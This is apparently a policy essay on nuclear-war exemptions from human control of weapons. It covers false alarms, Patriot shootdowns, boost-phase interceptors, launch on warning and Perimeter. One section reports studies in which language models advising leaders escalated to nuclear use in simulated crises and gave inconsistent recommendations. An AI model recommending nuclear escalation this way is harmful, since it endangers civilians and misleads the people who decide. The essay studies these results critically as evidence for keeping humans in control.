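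The best reply to the example is that governments would rarely use an exemption in quiet years. In a severe crisis, the annual rate of attack might rise to 0.2. If the rate of false alarms stayed the same, 80 percent of alarms would be real even without confirmation. But false alarms might also become more frequent as both sides moved their forces and tested each other's defences, and officers would be less inclined to doubt them. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that if the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had come at a time of serious tension, more nervous officials might have launched bombers or done worse. Calm helped staff recognise the November 1979 alarm as false, and they could not count on it in the kind of crisis for which a government would want an exemption.

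### Preparing for the exempt war

Even if it were always clear when the exemption applied, the drones built and crews trained for an exempt war would also be available in smaller wars. In a border war, only a software setting and an order would stop the drones from attacking without approval. The order might hold for years, but a general about to lose a city would know that the setting could be changed.

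A coded lock on the setting might stop the general, but it would do little to reassure the enemy. The enemy could not see the lock, so it would have to plan for unsupervised drones from the first day of any war. It might then build such drones itself, perhaps without a lock.

States cannot easily keep a separate set of equipment for nuclear war either. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* explains that some of the oldest American warning radars, built to detect a Soviet nuclear attack, now also track targets for missile defence. During the 1991 Gulf War, satellites designed to spot Soviet missiles gave warning of Iraqi Scuds with conventional warheads. The B-52 bomber carries both nuclear and conventional weapons. If a government used an exemption for nuclear war to skip testing a program that sorts warning data, the untested program would also process data from these radars when an enemy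 fired conventional missiles, and its errors could misdirect the interceptors.

Shared equipment can also make a conventional war look like the start of a nuclear one. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the physicist James Acton argues that a state might attack an enemy's satellites or radars to win a conventional war, and that the enemy might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike. Ukrainian drones reportedly damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but its doctrine already listed attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the possible reasons for using them. If a treaty had exempted wars that threatened a party's nuclear forces, Russia could have argued that the damage to one radar triggered the exemption, even though it had started the war and was fighting with conventional weapons.

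AI adds to this overlap. Nuclear forces depend on so many suppliers that Su and colleagues expect some contractors and subcontractors to use AI in producing equipment. To separate exempt software from the rest, an inspector would have to trace it through companies that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

### The American exception for Korea

For most of the past three decades, the United States has tried to confine its use of anti-personnel mines to a possible war on the Korean Peninsula. It made this exception because North Korea's large army stands close to Seoul. The limit was geographic, so officers could apply it far more easily than a test of whether a war threatened the nation's survival.

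| Date | President | Where American forces could use anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | Long-lived mines only in Korea, apart from training; self-destructing mines elsewhere too |
| 2004 | Bush | Long-lived mines only in Korea, until the end of 2010; self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2014 | Obama | Only in Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Only in Korea |
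| December 2025 | Trump | A Pentagon memo ends the Korean limit |

Obama put his land mine policy into a presidential directive in 2016, and Trump replaced it in January 2020, according to the Stimson Center. HSToday's *Trump Administration Loosens Obama-Era Restrictions on Land Mine Use* reports that the White House argued the limits could put American forces "at a severe disadvantage during a conflict". The defence secretary, Mark Esper, left the decision to use mines to combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in each region, according to The Washington Times (2020). The new policy replaced an exception for one possible war with a general permission that officers below the president could use.

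As a candidate, Joe Biden had called the new policy "reckless". In June 2022 his administration restored the Korean limit and committed to destroying any mines not needed to defend South Korea, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*. It also barred transferring mines to other countries for use outside Korea. In November 2024 the same administration announced that it would send mines to Ukraine. Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* describes this as a change to the 2022 policy. The administration called it a "limited exception", according to the Arms Control Association.

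On 2 December 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo rescinding Biden's landmine policy. He called mines a "force multiplier" and asked for a new policy within 90 days, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Under the memo, the new policy should lift the geographic limits. The memo also returned decisions about where to use mines to the combatant commanders, according to the Arms Control Association.

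The policy of limiting antipersonnel mines to Korea did not last. Obama's version lasted less than six years and Biden's about three and a half, and Biden made an exception for another war before his ended. American soldiers used mines less than the policies allowed. The Arms Control Association knows of only one isolated use, in Afghanistan in 2002, and none in the two years after the 2020 policy allowed them almost anywhere. This gives some support to defenders of an exemption, since permitting a weapon need not lead to its use. But the United States fought no army comparable to its own in those years, so restraint was easier than it would have been against one.

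When another war made mines attractive, as the war in Ukraine did, administrations changed the policy rather than reinterpreting the Korean exception. They could do this because the United States still had mines to use or give away, and the exception had helped to justify keeping them. A government with a stock of unsupervised drones for nuclear war would be in a similar position. During a long conventional war, it could decide that its enemy was also dangerous enough to justify using them.

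The mine limits were national policies that a president or defence secretary could cancel with a signature. A government bound by a treaty would have to break it or leave it, and the change would be slower and more public. The mine record is therefore better evidence about exemptions in directives such as the Pentagon's than about exemptions in treaties.

### What careful drafting could contain

Defenders of an exemption can accept much of this and answer that legislators routinely limit dangerous powers. Legislators can word the power narrowly, make it expire automatically and require a review after it is used.

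Narrow wording helps, but governments reinterpret it under pressure. In September 2001 the US Congress authorised force against those responsible for that month's attacks and those who harboured them. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on the same law to fight Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and was at war with it. An exemption that applies only after several nuclear explosions on a state's territory would be much harder to reinterpret, because other governments can detect the explosions. Governments would probably reinterpret wording about survival or grave threats, as the US did with the 2001 law.

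Automatic expiry has a mixed record. Several surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not renew them, so an expiry date can work. But after Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, following bombings in Birmingham, Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until permanent legislation took effect about 25 years later. For weapons, engineers could build the expiry into the software, as in the sample clause with its 72-hour limit. A drone would then stop even if its government had collapsed, which is an advantage over a law, although a functioning government could reset the clock.

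The best evidence for later review comes from the false alarms. By the time Hart and Goldwater reported, four months after the failures of June 1980, NORAD had changed its test message so that it no longer resembled a report of an attack. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before alerting the bombers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* says that NORAD also built a separate facility for testing software, to keep simulated attacks out of the live system. Investigators could likewise find and fix the faults after an exemption was opened by mistake, provided that somebody had kept records. Before June 1980 nobody had recorded such computer faults, which NORAD thought happened two or three times a year.

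In 1980 the mistake had killed nobody, and the investigators had a working government to report to. If drones attacked a foreign garrison on a false alarm, any review would have to take place while the garrison's country decided how to respond, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The review might prevent the exemption from being triggered by mistake again, but only if the first mistake had not started a war.

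Together, these limits could probably stop a government from invoking the exemption in an ordinary conventional war. The exemption would apply only after several of another state's nuclear weapons had exploded and people had confirmed the explosions without relying on a single computer system. The exempted weapons would also have to switch themselves off after a few days. But the exemption would then be no help to its supporters before the first warheads landed. Other states would still have to live with the drones a government had built to use under the exemption, in peacetime and in every war.

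## Whether nuclear war requires faster decisions than people can make

Some decisions in a nuclear war must be made faster than people can think, so supporters of an exemption could fairly object that one which begins only after the first warheads land is too late. A crew shooting down a missile, for example, may have less than a minute. Other decisions allow more time. A leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons has several minutes, sometimes twenty. If the leaders are already dead, surviving submarines can retaliate hours or days later.

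### How long missiles take to arrive

The best-known argument for machine speed in nuclear command is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They say a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about 15. For a hypersonic cruise missile, they quote a RAND engineer who thinks there may be six minutes between launch and impact. They were arguing for automation, so they had reason to choose alarming figures, but the 30-minute figure matches what American planners assumed in the 1960s.

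A missile flying at Mach 5, the speed given with the six-minute estimate, covers about 1.5 kilometres a second at high altitude, or about 540 kilometres in six minutes. The estimate therefore describes a missile fired from fairly close to its target, such as from a ship off the coast. It could reach Washington in that time, but not the American missile silos, which are much farther inland.

Hypersonic glide vehicles fly near Mach 20, roughly as fast as an ordinary intercontinental warhead. They reduce warning time more than flight time because they stay low, so ground radars detect them later. They can also turn, so the defender may not know the target until the end of the flight. Satellites should still detect the rocket that launches them.

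### Shooting down missiles near their targets

Short-range defences have the strongest claim to automation, and armed forces have automated them for decades. Patriot, the American army's main air-defence system, works roughly like this:

1. A radar detects an object, and a computer tracks it.
2. The computer classifies the object by its speed, height and path. It may be an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
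3. The battery sends a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
4. A screen shows the crew the result and, for a missile, the predicted point of impact.
5. In one mode, the crew must approve the shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless the crew stops it.

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow 20 seconds for detecting a launch, after which an officer checks the launch, the likely point of impact and the target's identity.

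In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots also shot down the British Tornado and the American F/A-18 in the same war.

Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, and the batteries shot down only about one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But of the engagements with the nine missiles and the two aircraft, 18 percent were against friendly targets. As with false alarms of nuclear attack, the share is large because real threats were so rare.

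The share of engagements against friendly aircraft would fall in a heavy attack. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, it would have been only about 0.2 percent. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic design "would be needed for heavy missile attacks", but objected that it was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and crowded skies. This is good evidence for giving interceptors more autonomy in a nuclear war, but it applies equally to a heavy attack with conventional missiles.

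The shootdowns also show a weakness in task exemptions that let defensive weapons fire only at objects, such as the one in Directive 3000.09. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile and fired under self-defence rules, according to The Cove, an Australian army website. In the other shootdown, the battery classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A rule against firing at crewed aircraft would not have saved either plane, because the batteries had identified both as missiles. The exemption therefore has to set standards for how a battery identifies its targets.

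Several safeguards failed together. The radio query system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment. Brookings thinks automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the deaths, but that other systems might have prevented them if they had worked. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, blames a complex mix of human and machine failures.

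An army research team recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. But people make these mistakes too. In the same war, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew had mistaken for an enemy one. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, thinking it was diving towards them although their Aegis defence system showed it climbing. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways, so a rule about equipment alone will leave much of the problem unaddressed.

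For short-range interceptors, the evidence supports loosening a rule that a person must approve each shot, with some conditions. Crews should use automatic mode only when an attack is too heavy for them to approve shots individually. The battery should have a working system for querying aircraft and a link to other radars, and it should be barred from firing into corridors set aside for friendly aircraft. In a nuclear war the radar link may fail early, and the commander would then have to choose between firing too slowly and firing at the wrong target.

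### Interceptors in orbit

The orbital interceptors that the Pentagon wants for its Golden Dome missile shield would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. Striking in this boost phase is attractive because the missile has not yet released decoys, but the phase is very short. The physicist Frederick Lamb sets out the timing in a talk abstract (Lamb, 2026, *The "Golden Dome"*). A solid-fuel missile typically burns for about 170 seconds, and one launched from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150. The defence probably could not fire in the first 45 seconds, even automatically. It would usually need at least another 30 to determine whether the rocket was an intercontinental missile on an attacking path. That leaves the interceptor 75 seconds to reach the missile.

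Any time a person spends thinking comes out of those 75 seconds. Lamb calculates that defending the continental United States against a single missile would take 4,000 interceptors, because nearly all of them would be over the wrong part of the earth at any moment. He adds that more time to decide would require substantially more interceptors. As a rough estimate, if an interceptor flies at a constant speed, the area it can cover grows with the square of its flight time, so halving the flight time quadruples the number needed.

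| Time to assess and decide | Flight time left | Interceptors needed against one missile |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 75 seconds | 4,000 (Lamb's figure) |
| 45 seconds | 60 seconds | About 6,300 |
| 60 seconds | 45 seconds | About 11,100 |

Half a minute for a human decision would therefore add about 7,000 interceptors for each attacking missile.

Lamb thinks stopping ten missiles would take 40,000 interceptors, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated 7,800 satellites for the same task, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Different assumptions about burn time may explain much of the gap. SpacePolicyOnline describes the boost phase as lasting three to five minutes, and by the same rough calculation a four-minute burn would reduce Lamb's 40,000 to about 8,300. Even with its lower estimate,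 CBO expects the orbital interceptors to account for about 70 percent of the shield's acquisition costs.

There is therefore hardly time for a person to approve each shot. But a rocket carrying astronauts also produces a bright plume as it climbs, so it could be mistaken for a missile. Destroying such a rocket over Russia during a crisis could start the war that the shield was supposed to prevent.

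People could still control such a system by deciding beforehand when and where it may fire. In a severe crisis, for example, a president could switch it on for a few hours against launches from specific missile fields. The country would then have no boost-phase defence in quiet times, although an attack is least likely then.

Interceptors that strike later, while the warheads coast through space, leave more time for a decision. The Space Force asked companies for prototypes of such interceptors in December 2025, after choosing 18 contractors for boost-phase prototypes, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). An official quoted in the article expects AI to be particularly important in the network that passes tracking data to interceptors. AI could do that job without also deciding when to fire.

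The Pentagon may never build the boost-phase interceptors. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says he will not produce them unless they are affordable and can be built in large numbers, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. The competing companies still have to prove that their interceptors work in space, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. If the Pentagon builds them, it would have to give up human approval for each shot and should adopt a strict rule on who may switch the system on.

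### Launching before the warheads land

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads explode. It is meant to save missiles in fixed silos, whose locations the enemy knows. To see how much time automation could add, suppose detecting the attack takes one minute, assessing it and reaching the president takes four, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes five. These three figures are invented, but the flight times come from Lowther and McGiffin.

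| Attacking missile | Flight time | Time left for the president | Time left if software assessed and decided instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Submarine-launched | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise | 6 minutes | None | None |

A president facing land-based missiles has time to think, although waiting for radar to confirm the attack would use up much of it. Automation would help most against submarine-launched missiles. It would not help against a missile that arrives in six minutes, because detecting the attack and launching a reply would take all of that time.

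But a country only needs to hurry if it would lose its ability to retaliate by waiting. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have submarines that can hide at sea and fire after an attack. Such a secure second-strike force makes it much less urgent to save the silos. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, B the benefit of launching the silo missiles before a real attack destroys them, and L the loss from launching at a country that has not attacked. Launching on warning does more good than harm only if:

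q × B > (1 − q) × L

In the earlier invented example, a single alarm had a 3.8 percent chance of being real, so B would have to be more than 25 times L to justify launching. Even if the chance were 80 percent, B would have to be more than a quarter of L, and L is close to the full harm of a nuclear war because the other country would probably retaliate. B is small by comparison if hundreds of warheads are safe at sea. Launching the silo missiles would not stop the warheads already on their way. The best reason to think B is large is that launching might destroy missiles the enemy had held back, but submarines could attack those too.

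A government without a secure force would value B more. North Korea, for example, might fear losing its whole arsenal in a first strike. Such a government could instead make its missiles harder to find by moving them by road or rail. Lowther and McGiffin suggest this for the United States as one of three alternatives to automation, but they object that it would mean absorbing a first strike, with many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership. Most of those people would also die under launch on warning.

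The Pentagon's 2013 report on nuclear employment strategy told planners to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, though it kept the option. Relying less on it seems a better response to short missile flight times than automating the decision. The evidence supports keeping the rule that a person must decide whether to launch.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments could keep that rule and still use AI to advise the person who decides. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study at King's College London, tested how language models reason in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

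On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Neither could see the other's choice before making its own. Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the side with more territory won.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a feature of the game that simulates accidents raised it to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

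GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. If software advising a president behaved similarly, its advice might be most aggressive in the kind of war that an exemption would cover.

There are good reasons not to take the 95 percent as a forecast:

- Twenty-one games are too few for precise rates, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.
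- The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and strategic nuclear threats earned their full value only once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Civilian deaths did not reduce a player's score.
- Some scenarios practically told the models to attack. One said that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that failing to act preemptively meant certain destruction.

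A later benchmark without this scoring produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked each to recommend one of five actions. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, and either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model. The questions were one-off and had fixed answers, so they resemble a real crisis even less than Payne's games do. Together, the two studies suggest that test design strongly affects how often models choose nuclear weapons.

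The benchmark's most worrying result for a leader is that the models often answered the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on average a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked only once would not know whether asking again would produce a different kind of answer. Three models chose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

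Studies from 2024 had already found that older models tended to escalate in simulated conflicts. Neither of the 2026 studies compared the models with people given the same task, so we cannot say that a human adviser would do better. But the 2026 studies do not support the idea that these systems become more trustworthy when survival is at stake.

### Approval without control

A leader who accepts an AI system's recommendation has formally made the decision. But if the leader cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one, requiring approval adds delay without adding protection. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too readily automation bias. The Patriot crews had learned this bias in training, while Petrov resisted it in 1983.

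The share of software errors that people catch is a better measure of human control than whether a person approved the decision. Suppose software wrongly reports an attack once in every 1,000 assessments. An officer who catches half of these errors cuts the rate to one in 2,000, while one who approves everything leaves it unchanged.

Armed forces could measure how often officers catch errors by including false warnings and bad recommendations in exercises, without telling participants which ones they were. Airport security software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether staff notice them. If officers approved nearly all of the planted errors, the military would know that its human control was mostly nominal.

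To catch errors, people need information that did not pass through the same software, such as raw radar data. They also need time to look at it and the freedom to refuse without ruining their careers. The president in the earlier example, with four minutes and a single recommended strike, has no independent information and little time. For launch decisions, governments should therefore tighten the rules on the analysis that leaders receive. They could require an independent assessment and more than one option, always including the option to wait. This would take some time, but a country with submarines at sea can accept the delay.

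### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

A missile that arrives six minutes after launch could kill a president before anyone has asked for a decision about retaliating. An enemy that believed nobody else could order retaliation might be tempted to attack. Automatic retaliation is meant to remove that temptation.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation in the 1980s. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers, especially through David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In his account, the leadership would activate Perimeter in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch. They could fire rockets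 that flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

If Hoffman is right, officers in a bunker made the final decision under Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin quote his description of the system as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order, but they leave out the officers. They also cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. It is unclear whether officers still make the final decision.

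Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the Perimeter retaliation system, made the best argument for such a system. He thought it made a hasty launch less likely because a leader who saw an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited by Payne, suggest that automation can also make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

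Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the president choose responses in advance and that an AI system detect an attack, decide which response fitted it and order the launch. They called this a dead hand, but unlike Perimeter, the system would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles, without waiting for explosions or for the president's death. The proposal therefore automates launch on warning, and false alarms are as dangerous for it as for any other version of that policy. A system relying on the faulty American displays of June 1980 could have launched within minutes.

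The two authors acknowledge that a program can master the game of Go by playing it repeatedly, but cannot practice nuclear conflict in the same way. They also write that AI's failures are "numerous". Their main concern, they write, is the shrinking time for decisions, whichever solution the United States chooses.

Their article soon drew criticism. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) pointed out the similarities to the Soviet system. *Whither Skynet?* (O’Brien, 2019) argued within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

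One strong objection is that deterring an attack that would kill a country's leaders depends on retaliation being likely, and speed adds little. An enemy that expects to lose its cities gains almost nothing from losing them a day later. People can make that threat without a machine. British prime ministers write sealed letters to the commanders of nuclear submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A commander opens the letter only after trying to establish that the government no longer exists, which can take far longer than a missile's flight. Other governments can name successors or give senior officers authority in advance. An officer with the power to launch might misuse it, but can also notice that a radio has failed or that the war has ended.

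Yarynich's argument applies equally to these arrangements. A leader who trusts the submarines to retaliate can wait out an uncertain warning without switching on an automatic system. Automatic retaliation could be more useful to a government whose nuclear forces might not survive a first strike, but that government would probably also have poorer sensors and communications, which would raise the risk of launching by mistake.

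For retaliation, the evidence supports tightening the rule. After an attack, a person should have to decide whether to launch, and a leader's earlier decision to activate a machine should not count as that decision. A new agreement should include this requirement, because the 2024 pledge by China and the United States does not.
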